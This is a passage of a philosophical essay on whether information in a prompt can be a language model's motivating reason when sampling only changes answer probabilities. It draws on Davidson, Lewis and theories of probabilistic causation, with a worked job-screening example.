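# When a Consideration Only Shifts the Odds: Motivating Reasons and Probabilistic Dependence in Sampled Model Outputs

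## Sampled outputs and reasons for acting

A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which an agent acts. For example, a woman might take an umbrella for the reason that it is raining. Philosophers developed this idea for human beings, mostly with cases in mind where the reason settles what the person does. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not fit those cases well. A model responds to a prompt (its input text) by computing probabilities for the possible continuations, and software then usually picks among them at random. Information in the prompt can therefore make an answer more likely without making it certain, and the same prompt can yield "yes" one time and "no" the next. Whether that information can still be the model's motivating reason depends partly on how the sampling works and partly on what a reason is.

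### From logits to an answer

A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, uses the prompt "The cat sat on the", for which a model assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark".

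These probabilities start out as scores. The final layer of the network gives each token *i* a number *z<sub>i</sub>*, its logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the developer or user sets. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is $p_i/p_j = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, so raising the temperature flattens the distribution. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable as the other at *T* = 0.5, about 2.7 times as probable at *T* = 1, and about 1.6 times as probable at *T* = 2.

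Suppose, to make the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary has only three tokens and that their logits are 2 for "mat", 1 for "sofa" and −1 for "banana". The formula then gives:

| Temperature | "mat" | "sofa" | "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

As *T* falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the token with the largest logit. Always taking that token is called greedy decoding, and this is what a "temperature 0" setting usually means, since the formula is undefined at *T* = 0.

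Many systems add a second setting, top-p truncation. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the others and rescales the rest to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.9 and *T* = 1 in the example above, "mat" and "sofa" together reach about 96%, so the software keeps only those two, and their probabilities rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. "Banana", which had a small chance before, can no longer be sampled.

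Next the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. It repeats this until the model produces an end token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, so one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the text.

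Short descriptions of language models sometimes leave out the random draw. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe generation as repeatedly appending the most probable next token, which is greedy decoding. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the software as selecting a token of relatively high probability, which leaves room for chance, and note that developers build chatbots by sampling from the underlying model. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. The puzzle about reasons arises under sampling, where the same prompt often gives different answers.

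A model's *output distribution* is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible answers for one prompt and one set of sampling settings. A *run* is one draw from that distribution, like one throw of a loaded die, and it gives one answer. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the value of *p* produces a new output distribution, even though the trained network stays the same. A user usually sees a single run, and a single "yes" shows only that "yes" had a probability above zero.

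### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers use the word "reason" for several things. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016, revised 2024) sorts them by the question each one answers.

A *normative* reason is a fact that favours an action. For example, a British finance minister is considering a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, and that fact favours introducing it whether or not the minister thinks about it.

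A *motivating* reason is the consideration the agent actually acts on. Suppose the Chancellor is corrupt and brings in the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. There is still a good reason for the tax, but it is not *her* reason. The company's profits motivate her, but they don't count in favour of the tax.

An *explanatory* reason is a fact that explains why the agent acted, and it need not favour the action or figure in the agent's thinking. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him to act, but a fact about Othello explains the killing, namely that he believes she is unfaithful.

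An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses experiments in which the gap between explaining and motivating is wider. People who choose among identical items tend to take the one on the right. When asked why, they cite a superior quality that the item does not have. A bias towards the right helps explain the choice, but nobody treated the item's position as a reason to choose it. An influence on a choice can therefore be real and measurable without being a motivating reason for it.

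Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a motivating reason is. For much of the twentieth century most took it to be a mental state of the agent, such as a belief together with a desire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now counts this as a minority view. Jonathan Dancy objects that the reason someone acts on must be the sort of thing that could also be a good reason for acting. Good reasons are facts, and a mental state is not a fact. Another objection is that Othello, as he deliberates, thinks about what Desdemona has done and hardly at all about his own beliefs. The main rival accounts identify the motivating reason with what the agent believes, which is a fact on one account and a true or false proposition on the other. On either account the candidate reasons in a prompt are of the right type, because "the applicant has led a team" can be true and can favour an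 interview. But most accounts also require the agent to at least believe the consideration, and on an influential view the agent must also take it to count in favour of the action.

### Davidson's challenge and the flip test

The most influential argument about what links a reason to an action comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in the second edition of *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson first explains what it takes to have a reason. The agent has some favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (a desire, a principle, a passing urge) and believes that this action is of that kind. Someone who flips a switch, for example, wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Together, the attitude and belief make the action intelligible by showing what the agent saw in it.

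Davidson objects that this is not enough. Someone may have a reason that makes an action intelligible, and may go on to perform the action, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". In an example he takes from A. I. Melden, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, and he raises his arm. But he might have raised it to wave to a friend on the pavement. In the encyclopedia's example, a person thinks she has two reasons to hoover early in the morning: she will have no time later, and the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbour. She may be moved by only one of them.

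For Davidson, an agent acts on a reason only if that reason causes the action. Speaks (2004), in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, presents the main argument for this view as the lack of any real alternative, because accounts that leave out causation do not explain the "because" in "she did it because of the noise". Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, credits Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon with meeting Davidson's challenge without causes, but defends the causal view on a different ground. People often do what they have reason to do, and this would be an enormous coincidence if reasons did not cause actions. Because that argument relies on a pattern over many actions, it supports the claim that reasons generally cause actions but does not identify which of two reasons got somebody out of bed to hoover.

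The natural way to identify the reason someone acted on is to imagine one of the candidate reasons gone. Under this *flip test*, a consideration counts as a reason for a choice only if removing it would have changed the choice. The earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry applies the same kind of reasoning to Othello. Had he not believed that Desdemona was unfaithful, he would not have killed her, even if he had still wanted to restore his reputation. In the hoovering case, if the woman would still have hoovered at seven in the morning with a free afternoon and the same neighbour, lack of time was not what moved her.

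The flip test has known weaknesses, even for people. It can pass considerations that the person did not act on. Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought that he could do this by loosening his grip unnerves him so badly that his hand slips. He would have held on without the want and the belief, so both pass the test, yet he did not let go intentionally or for a reason. The test can also miss reasons. If the lack of time and the noise would each have been enough to get the woman hoovering, removing either one changes nothing, so neither passes, although she may well have acted on both.

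These problems concern which changes matter. In each case, there is supposed to be a definite answer about what the agent would have done. We may be unsure whether the woman would have hoovered anyway, but we do not usually doubt that there is an answer.

### An interview that depends on chance

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The prompt contains the application and asks whether to invite the applicant to an interview, yes or no. There are two versions of the prompt, identical except that one includes the fact that the applicant has led a team. Suppose the model answers yes 60% of the time with that fact and 40% of the time without it.

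If the answer is a single token, either "yes" or "no", sampled at temperature 1, then by the softmax formula the logit for "yes" is about 0.41 above the logit for "no" when the prompt mentions the team, and about 0.41 below it when the prompt does not. The consideration therefore shifts the gap between the two logits by about 0.81 in favour of "yes".

In one run, the prompt includes the fact that the applicant has led a team, and the model answers yes. Was that fact the reason for the answer?

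In the flip test, we delete the information and see whether the choice changes. But deleting it only gives us a new output distribution, 40% yes and 60% no, which doesn't determine a choice. For the climber or the woman with the hoover, the difficulty would have been getting the facts. Here we can have all the facts the test seems to need, including the exact value of every logit, and still not know whether the answer would have been different.

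One could run the shortened prompt once and use the result as the verdict. With probability 0.6 the answer is no and the team counts as a reason, and with probability 0.4 the answer is still yes and the team does not count. Two people testing the same original answer would therefore reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time, purely because of random sampling in the test.

Another possibility is to compare the more probable answer in each condition. This gives a definite result, since the choice flips from "no" without the information to "yes" with it. But the result depends on which side of 50% the probabilities fall. A consideration that raised the probability of "yes" from 60% to 95% would fail this version of the test, while one that raised it from 49% to 51% would pass. It is hard to see why only the smaller influence should count as the reason.

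Alternatively, one can insist that the question is about this particular run, and that there is a fact about what it would have produced if the team had not been mentioned. Philosophers disagree about whether such a fact exists when the outcome is a matter of chance.

If the model assesses 1,000 such applicants, about 600 get an interview when it is told that they have led a team, and about 400 do when it isn't. The information therefore makes a difference of about 200 interviews, but these totals don't show whether any particular applicant among the 600 got her interview because she had led a team. The flip test would give a definite result if the probabilities with and without the information were 100% and 0%, or 100% and 100%. It gives no definite result between such extremes, where the probability of an answer sampled at an ordinary temperature usually lies.

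So if a consideration can be a motivating reason for a sampled answer, it needs some other test, and three questions come up at once:

1. Is it enough that the consideration made the answer more probable, or does being moved by a reason take something more?
2. If raising the probability is enough, how large must the increase be? Going from 40% to 60% looks like a serious influence. Going from 40% to 40.1% does not, though it too is an increase.
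3. Relative to which sampling settings should one measure the increase? The figures 60% and 40% belong to one temperature and one value of *p*, and other settings give other figures for the same model and the same prompt, which can alter the verdict.

### Whether models have motives at all

The discussion so far treats a model as able to act for reasons, which many people deny. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the idea. As Millière and Buckner report their argument, we reliably recognise when someone is answering a question, the same practice applies to chatbots, and only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question. Millière and Buckner trace the sceptical view to critiques by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. On that view, ascribing beliefs or desires to a language model is a category error that comes from our habit of seeing human qualities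 in things that lack them. Others take positions in between. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world but find the evidence inconclusive on whether their behaviour is stable enough for beliefs and desires. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, accept ascriptions of belief and desire as a reasonable default that further evidence can overturn, but urge more caution about consciousness.

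We can ask the three questions above conditionally, without first settling this dispute. If a system acts on considerations, and one of them raised the probability of its answer from 40% to 60%, was that consideration its reason? Someone who agrees with Cappelen and Dever can apply the answer to models directly, while someone who agrees with Bender can still ask whether randomness would be a further obstacle, besides the absence of beliefs. An objector may also deny that a random draw is a choice at all, and that objection would apply to a human whose decisions came about in the same way.

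## Causes that raise the probability of their effects

Most causes do not guarantee their effects. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it and some people who never smoked do. To allow for this, some philosophers proposed that a cause makes its effect more probable. Davidson held that a reason for an action must cause the action. If causes need only make their effects more probable, a consideration that raises the probability of a "yes" from 40% to 60% might meet his requirement.

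### From correlation to cause

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), Christopher Hitchcock starts from the simplest version of the idea. C causes E just in case

$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C)$$

The left side is the probability of E given that C occurs, and the right side is its probability given that C does not. Smoking satisfies the inequality, and hexing salt rightly does not. Hexed salt always dissolves in water, but so does ordinary salt, so the hex doesn't change the probability of dissolving.

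The inequality is too broad to define causation, though. Whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C, so the definition would make lung cancer a cause of smoking. The inequality also holds between two effects of a common cause. When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm often follows. Storms are more probable when the mercury has fallen, but the falling mercury does not cause them.

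Hans Reichenbach dealt with the barometer in *The Direction of Time* (1956) through what he called screening off. An event B screens E off from C when, given B, C makes no further difference to E:

$$P(E \mid C \text{ and } B) = P(E \mid B)$$

Given that the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm, so the pressure drop screens the storm off from the reading. On Reichenbach's definition, C causes E if C comes before E, C raises the probability of E, and no event earlier than C or simultaneous with it screens E off from C. Patrick Suppes independently gave an equivalent definition in 1970. The restriction to earlier or simultaneous events keeps the definition from ruling out genuine causes that work through intermediate steps. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, the tar screens cancer off from smoking, but smoking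 still counts as a cause because the tar comes after it.

A common cause can also hide a real influence. Suppose the company in the interview example fills junior and senior posts, and its records show these results for 200 applicants:

| Post | Has led a team | Has not led a team |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 16 yes out of 20 (80%) | 48 yes out of 80 (60%) |
| Senior | 32 yes out of 80 (40%) | 4 yes out of 20 (20%) |
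| Both together | 48 yes out of 100 (48%) | 52 yes out of 100 (52%) |

Within each kind of post, applicants who have led a team get a yes 20 percentage points more often. In the combined figures they get a yes less often, because most of them apply for the senior posts, where the model outputs yes less often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Nancy Cartwright (1979) and Brian Skyrms (1980) pointed out that it undermines the inequality even as a necessary condition for causation.

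Cartwright's remedy was to compare like with like. C causes E if and only if

$$P(E \mid C \text{ and } B) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C \text{ and } B)$$

for every background context B. A background context settles, for each of the other causes of E, whether it is present or absent. It leaves out anything that C itself brings about, for the same reason that Reichenbach exempted the tar. One therefore has to know some causes before one can test for others, and so the definition no longer reduces causation to probability.

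Ellery Eells (1991) classified factors by how they change the probability of an effect E across contexts. A factor that raises the probability of E in every context is a positive cause, one that lowers it in every context is a negative cause, and one that leaves it unchanged in every context is neutral. Any other factor is a mixed cause. If having led a team raised the probability of "yes" for applicants to senior posts but lowered it for applicants to junior posts, by making them look overqualified, it would be a mixed cause of "yes".

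John Dupré thought it too strict to require that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every context. If a very rare gene made smoking protective for the few people who carry it, we would still say that smoking causes lung cancer. He proposed averaging over contexts, weighting each by how common it is, which is also what a randomised trial measures. If half the posts in the table are junior and half are senior, the average is 60% with the team and 40% without. These figures match the original interview example, but here they describe a mixture of applications, not the chances of any single one. Hitchcock thinks Eells and Dupré disagree mainly about how to use the word "cause", since they agree on which factors make a difference and in which contexts.

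### Lewis on the single case

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of general causation, while "Jill's smoking caused her lung cancer" is a claim of particular causation, which philosophers also call actual or singular causation. The claim about Jill implies that she smoked and developed lung cancer. When we ask for the reason behind a "yes" to one applicant, we are asking about a particular event.

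David Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) gives the best-known probabilistic account of particular causation. Suppose that *c* and *e* both occur, and that *e* has chance *x* immediately after *c*. If *c* had not occurred and the chance of *e* at that same time would have been very much less than *x*, then *e* depends causally on *c*, and *c* is a cause of *e*. This kind of dependence is called chancy causal dependence.

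*x* need not be high. Lewis imagines a bomb wired to a randomiser, such as a counter next to a radioactive source. If the bomb goes off, setting it up caused the explosion, however low the randomiser was set, because an explosion would have been far less probable without that act. Lewis supports this by appealing to how we talk. We say that a low setting makes it *unlikely* that the act will cause an explosion, but if improbable events could not have causes, a low enough setting would make it impossible for the act to cause one.

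Lewis uses "very much less" to mean less by a large factor, and he says explicitly that he does not mean a large difference. Removing a cause might cut the chance of its effect from 100% to 10%, from 10% to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%, and all three count equally. He gives no figure for how large the factor must be.

For the interview, the factor is 60/40, or 1.5. People would not ordinarily call 40% very much less than 60%, so on the natural reading of Lewis's clause the "yes" does not depend causally on the fact that the applicant has led a team. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, an answer that already has a 40% chance can become at most 2.5 times as likely, and one that starts at 80% at most 1.25 times. Even a consideration that made "yes" certain would fall well short of Lewis's tenfold examples in either case. But a consideration that raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 1%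 does satisfy the clause, although the answer remains very improbable.

The factor also depends on which answer the model gave. Suppose a consideration raises the probability of "yes" from 90% to 99%. "Yes" becomes 1.1 times as likely, while "no" falls from 10% to 1%, a factor of ten. Lewis's test therefore finds almost no dependence when the model says "yes" with the consideration present, but strong dependence when it says "no" without the consideration and we treat the absence as the candidate cause. This difference is reasonable for rare events such as explosions, but awkward for a choice between two answers, where both results come from the same shift in the model's probabilities.

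Lewis states his condition with counterfactuals about chances rather than conditional probabilities, partly because of the problem of common causes. Hitchcock (2004) illustrates this problem in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* with Barney, who smokes, coughs and develops lung cancer. Coughers get lung cancer more often than other people. But if Barney had not coughed, he would still have smoked and his chance of cancer would have been the same, so the cough did not cause his cancer.

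Lewis's other reason is that P(*e* given not-*c*) is a quotient with P(not-*c*) as its denominator, so it is undefined when *c* was certain to happen. In a deterministic world every event that occurs was certain, so a theory built on conditional probabilities could not be applied there. Lewis wanted one analysis that works whether or not the world is deterministic, because people who disagree about determinism make the same everyday causal claims.

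He says that a chance event can have a cause even though nothing causes it to happen *rather than* not happen. He also rejects the objection that a rise in probability from 3% to 88% makes causation only probable. That objection depends on what would have happened in the same case without the cause.

The figures of 60% and 40% therefore establish a general causal claim, relative to one prompt and one set of sampling settings: mentioning the team tends to produce "yes". That tendency is also present in the runs that end in "no". Whether the team was a cause of a particular "yes" depends on which theory of particular causation we choose. If any increase in probability is enough, the team was a cause of all 600 invitations that the model gives to 1,000 such applicants, but on the natural reading of Lewis's clause it was a cause of none of them.

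### Causes that make their effects less likely

Some causes seem to lower the probability of their effects. In Lewis's example, two systems can each produce the same effect, and the more reliable one is already running. Someone throws a switch that turns it off and turns on the less reliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch made the effect less probable, yet it caused the effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a similar case with numbers. Billy and Suzy are aiming rocks at a bottle. Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, but there is a 10% chance that he departs from his plan. Billy hits 90% of the time and Suzy hits 50% of the time. Suzy throws, Billy holds back, and her rock breaks the bottle. If she had not thrown, the bottle would have had an 81% chance of breaking. Her throw reduced that to 54.5%.

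Lewis replies that causation can run through a chain of dependence, even when the last event does not depend on the first. Here the middle link is Suzy's rock in mid-air, just after Billy has held back. Her throw made it far more likely that the rock would be there, and by then the bottle would almost certainly have survived without it. Each event in the chain raises the probability of the next, even though the throw lowers the probability that the bottle breaks.

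This reply needs an intermediate event, and it does not cover every case. Germund Hesslow gave a standard example in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Suppose, using invented figures, that thrombosis affects 10 in 10,000 women who become pregnant in a given year and 1 in 10,000 women who do not, and that the pill adds 3 in 10,000 to either group. Suppose also that the pill cuts the chance of pregnancy from 50% to 2%. Then the overall rate is 5.5 in 10,000 without the pill and about 4.2 with it. In this example, the pill lowers the probability of thrombosis, although it causes thrombosis in some women.

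Cartwright's background contexts do not help here, because her definition does not hold fixed anything that the candidate cause affects, and the pill affects pregnancy. Luke Fenton-Glynn's 2017 definition, which the encyclopedia entry describes, does allow some intermediate events to be held fixed as they actually were. If a woman on the pill did not become pregnant and then had a thrombosis, this definition counts the pill as a cause, because with pregnancy ruled out the pill raises the chance of thrombosis from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. It also counts Suzy's throw as a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, her throw raises the chance of breakage from 1% (the entry's allowance for some other cause) to 50%.

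Hitchcock prefers another reply, which he applies to a golfer who slices her shot badly but whose ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. The slice lowered the ball's chance of going in compared with a clean shot, but raised it compared with not swinging. On his view, neither is the objectively correct comparison. Causal claims have an implicit "rather than" clause, so "the slice caused the hole-in-one" and "the ball went in despite the slice" can both be true.

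Northcott (2009), in *Natural-born determinists*, accepts this for general advice but not for the particular shot. He says people still firmly judge that the slice caused this ball to go in, even when the alternative was a clean shot.

Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, doubts that our judgements about causes that seem to lower the probability of their effects are firm enough to settle anything. In her version of the squirrel example, a squirrel kicks a well-hit golf ball away from the cup, and the ball rebounds off a branch and drops in. Philosophers have held that the kick caused the hole-in-one, that it did not, and that it caused the hole-in-one even though the ball went in despite the kick.

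Hugh Mellor had tried to get past these conflicting intuitions by arguing that causes must raise the chances of their effects because a cause is evidence for its effect, explains it, and is a means to it. Beebee accepts these links but denies that they support his conclusion. An effect is evidence for its cause without raising the cause's chance, so evidence does not require chance-raising. If explaining an event is just citing its causes, as Lewis thought, then a cause that lowers its effect's chance explains it as well as any other cause does. And a climber who gets safely down a mountain by the worst route has still used that route as a means of getting down. Beebee concludes that the everyday concept of causation does not settle whether causes must raise chances, and that any theory will conflict with some intuitions.

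### Raising the odds and causing nothing

These theories have more trouble with events that raise the probability of an outcome but do not cause it, even though the outcome occurs. In Hitchcock's example, two gunmen fire independently at a Ming vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The first hits and shatters the vase, and the second misses. The second shot raised the chance that the vase would shatter from 50% to 75%, but did not cause it to shatter. In Beebee's example, a man's enemies separately poison his soup and his coffee. He tosses a coin to choose between them, drinks the coffee and dies. Poisoning the soup raised his chance of dying from 50% to 100%, but did not cause his death, because he never ate the soup.

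Lewis and Paul Humphreys would say of some similar cases that there is no further question about which factor was responsible. Humphreys discusses a mouse that develops a tumour after exposure to two carcinogens, each of which raises the chance of a tumour. He argues that both contributed to the chance, and that whether a tumour then occurs is sheer chance. Hitchcock calls this picture a "probability pool". In his illustration, two men put down a dollar each at the same moment and buy two lottery tickets in both their names. One ticket wins, but there is no fact about whose dollar bought it. Similarly, two people pulling on a rope might each have a 50% chance of breaking it alone and a 75% chance together. If the rope breaks, it makes no sense to credit only one pull.

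The rope and the vase have the same probabilities, 50% and 75%, so these cannot distinguish the two cases. With the vase, we can trace a bullet. Hitchcock considers several ways of building that into the theory, such as requiring a continuous process between cause and effect, describing the effect in more detail, or checking the probability again just before the vase shatters. He finds none of them fully convincing. For example, the last works only if at some point the second bullet has no chance of hitting, but our verdict about the vase does not seem to depend on such details. He keeps the probabilistic theory for general causal tendencies, since people still believe that shooting at vases tends to break them, but thinks its scope in particular cases still needs to be worked out.

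Northcott solves this by changing when we assess the probabilities. Standard theories use the chance of the effect at the time of the candidate cause. He uses the probability of the effect at the time of the effect, when it has either happened or not, and compares that with what the probability would have been at that time without the candidate cause. Where we cannot tell what would have happened, we use our best estimate.

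| Case | Chance at the time, with and without | Probability in hindsight, with and without | Northcott's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sliced shot | 0.1% and 5% | 100% and about 5% | almost certainly a cause |
| The second gunman's shot | 75% and 50% | 100% and 100% | not a cause |
| One person's pull on the rope | 75% and 50% | 100% and unknown | possibly a cause |

The second gunman gets 100% in both cases because the first bullet would have hit the vase even if he had not fired.

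The verdicts match most people's reactions, but they depend on treating what would have happened as settled even where chance was involved. Northcott accepts this, and explains it by saying that people are determinists by temperament and look for a definite answer in hindsight. He can then keep the ordinary view that causes raise the chances of their effects at the time, and attribute the counterexamples to a bias in our judgement. He admits that his evidence for the bias consists of reactions to thought experiments like these, and that he knows of no psychological study that tests it directly.

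### What is easier with a language model

The confounding that troubled Reichenbach and Cartwright can be eliminated when the causes are sentences in a prompt. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, distinguishes observing a variable's value from intervening to set it, and writes the probability after an intervention as P(E | do(C)). The company's records are observations, and they mix the effect of having led a team with the effect of applying for a senior post. But anyone with access to the model can add or delete the sentence about the team in one application and leave every other word unchanged. The choice to add it does not depend on the kind of post, and the rest of the prompt is a single, fully specified background context.

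Lewis disliked chances that attach to single events and used them only because he thought some scientific theories needed them. For a language model, these chances are also available. When the model answers with a single token, the softmax formula gives the chance of "yes" directly, and for longer answers one can estimate it from repeated runs. The model has an output distribution even for a prompt that has never occurred before, so the comparison never involves dividing by zero.

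One-token answers also fit the probability pool unusually well. Once the facts in the prompt have set the probability, a single random draw determines the answer. If two facts about the applicant both raised the probability of "yes", no later event could show that one of them worked and the other did not. The random number that selects the token comes later, but it is no more connected to one fact than to the other. Such an answer is like the rope example rather than the vase example. The two facts may be distinguishable when the model writes a reasoning trace first, because it might use one of them in the trace and ignore the other.

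### What stays hard

An experimenter still has to decide what to compare the prompt with, and that choice can change whether the prompt appears to be a cause. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, illustrates the problem with an example from Humphreys. Patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose of a drug, and 0.9 on a strong dose. If the patients who don't get the moderate dose are split equally between the placebo and the strong dose, their probability of recovery is 0.55, so the moderate dose appears to prevent recovery. If placebo patients outnumber strong-dose patients by more than five to two, the moderate dose appears to cause recovery, even though the drug's effects are the same.

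Humphreys's solution is to compare each cause with a neutral state, here the placebo. Hitchcock replies that many causes have no such state. If we treated zero as the neutral state for blood pressure, for example, we would have to say that dangerously high blood pressure promotes survival. He proposes that we stop looking for a single answer and describe a variable's influence by the function that gives the probability of the effect at each of the variable's values. Someone who says that a moderate dose causes recovery is reporting one comparison within that function.

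Whether a detail in a prompt raises the probability of an output also depends on the alternative. Suppose that "yes" has a probability of 40% when the application does not mention leadership, 25% when it states that the applicant has never led a team, 60% when she has led one, and 85% when she has run a department. Having led a team then raises the probability of "yes" by a factor of 1.5 compared with no mention of leadership and by a factor of 2.4 compared with never having led a team, but lowers it compared with having run a department. Deleting the sentence may not give a neutral comparison, because an application that does not mention leadership may itself suggest that the applicant has no experience of it.

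A sentence's influences can also cancel. The fact that the applicant has led a team might make her seem both capable and likely to leave soon, and the 60% and 40% give only the net effect. A second sentence might leave the probability unchanged because it has two strong effects that offset each other. Researchers who infer causes from statistics usually assume that such exact cancellation does not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this assumption as a rule of method, not a truth about causation, and notes that Cartwright and Holly Andersen think cancellation is common. An unchanged output distribution is therefore good evidence that a sentence had no net effect, but weaker evidence that it played no part.

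Finally, one reason can serve as a backup for another, as in the hoovering case. Suppose the application also mentions that the applicant has managed a budget. "Yes" has a probability of 10% with neither fact, 60% with either one alone, and 62% with both. Deleting either fact from the full application barely changes the probability, so neither passes Lewis's test, although together they make "yes" about six times as likely. If the answer is a single token, no sampled event comes between the application and the answer that could form a chain like the one from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle. Northcott's method also fails here, and he concedes that his account does not solve cases of overdetermination and pre-emption.

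## What the same run would have produced without the consideration

Northcott's hindsight method and the flip test both depend on what would have happened without the candidate cause. That is easy to say for the Ming vase, because the first bullet was already on its way. In the interview example, we need to know what the particular run that answered yes would have produced if the prompt hadn't mentioned the team. This is a single-run counterfactual, and it is not obvious that such counterfactuals have definite answers when chance is involved.

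### Lewis and the hidden fact

In his postscripts to *Causation*, Lewis describes an event *e* that has an 88% chance of occurring after *c*, and does occur. Without *c*, its chance would have been 3%. On Lewis's theory, *c* is a cause of *e*, not just probably a cause. He imagines an opponent who objects that *e* most likely would not have happened without *c*, in which case *c* caused it. But there is a 3% chance that *e* would have happened anyway, in which case *c* did not cause it. Since we can't tell which case is actual, the opponent concludes that we have "a probable case of plain causation" and not a plain case of probabilistic causation.

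On this objection, the flip test still works for the interview, because it has a result even though we don't know what it is. There is a 60% chance that the model would have answered no without the information about the team, in which case that information made the difference, and a 40% chance that it would have answered yes anyway.

Lewis replies that one of these counterfactuals could be true only because of some feature of the actual world that carries over to the imagined situation without *c* and settles there whether *e* occurs. The laws of nature and the facts up to that moment cannot settle this, because the example stipulates that *e* is a matter of chance. Later facts cannot do it either, because we normally do not hold them fixed when we ask what would have happened if things had gone differently, and Lewis argues that doing so produces false counterfactuals and false conclusions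 about causes. The only remaining candidate is a feature that depends neither on the world's history nor on its laws and chances, and Lewis thinks it unreasonable to believe in such a thing on the strength of one intuition.

Lewis mentions two groups with weightier motives for his opponent's view, although neither persuades him. Some theologians, such as Luis de Molina, held that God knows what free creatures would have done in circumstances that never arose. Some physicists assume that a measurement nobody made would still have had a definite result. Lewis also distinguishes his opponent from Robert Stalnaker, who accepts that either *e* would have occurred without *c* or it would not have. Stalnaker thinks neither half is determinately true, because our language leaves open which one to count as true. Lewis regards that as a small disagreement about semantics, whereas his opponent believes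 in an extra fact that settles which half is true.

Lewis concedes that the objection is correct in cases of "counterfeit chance", where what we call chance is only our ignorance of details that have already fixed the outcome but are too small for anyone to discover in advance. Those details carry over to the situation without *c* and determine whether *e* would have occurred there.

### Replaying the random number

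That concession matters a great deal for language models, because the chance in them is usually simulated. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, explains that almost all computers are deterministic, so sampling software relies on a pseudo-random number generator. This function starts from an arbitrary value, called the seed, and computes numbers between 0 and 1 that look random. The seed might be the time when the program runs.

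Inverse-transform sampling is a common way to turn such a number into an answer. The software lists the possible answers in a fixed order, adds up their probabilities, and picks the first answer where the running total exceeds the random number. If "yes" is listed first, the model in the interview example answers yes for any number below 0.6 when the prompt mentions the team, and for any number below 0.4 when it does not.

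So if the number was 0.25, the answer would have been yes with or without the team. If it was 0.5, the answer was yes with the team but would have been no without it. Anyone who knows the number can apply the flip test and get a definite result. Someone who knows only that the answer was yes can infer that the number was between 0 and 0.6. The probability that it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and so that the team made the difference, is one third.

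Beckers calls this the literal interpretation of a language model, and he rejects it. Suppose a model takes its seed from the clock and responds to a prompt on Tuesday. On the literal interpretation, what it would most likely have produced for a different prompt is entirely different from what it would have produced for that different prompt on Wednesday, although the day of the week has nothing to do with either prompt. The same is true of the processor's running time or any other detail used to set the seed. Beckers compares language models with programs that make random choices. The theory of such programs normally treats the probabilities as basic and ignores how a particular machine generates them.

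This is a good reason not to rest general claims about a model on the literal interpretation. It has less force against a question about one applicant on one Tuesday, which is already about a particular machine on a particular day. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as "the same run". If the seed comes from the clock, a shorter prompt might reach the sampler a few milliseconds sooner and get a different seed, and one would have to decide whether to keep the old seed or use the new one. Language models also keep no record of their own sampling, so nobody can replay the run unless somebody has recorded the state of the generator.

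### A fresh draw

Beckers prefers what he calls the idealized interpretation, which treats each token as a truly random draw from the model's probabilities. To find out what the model might have produced for a different prompt, we just run it on that prompt. He calls this the simple semantics. In symbols, if the model produced *y* for prompt *x*, the probability that it would have produced *y\** for prompt *x\** is

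$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

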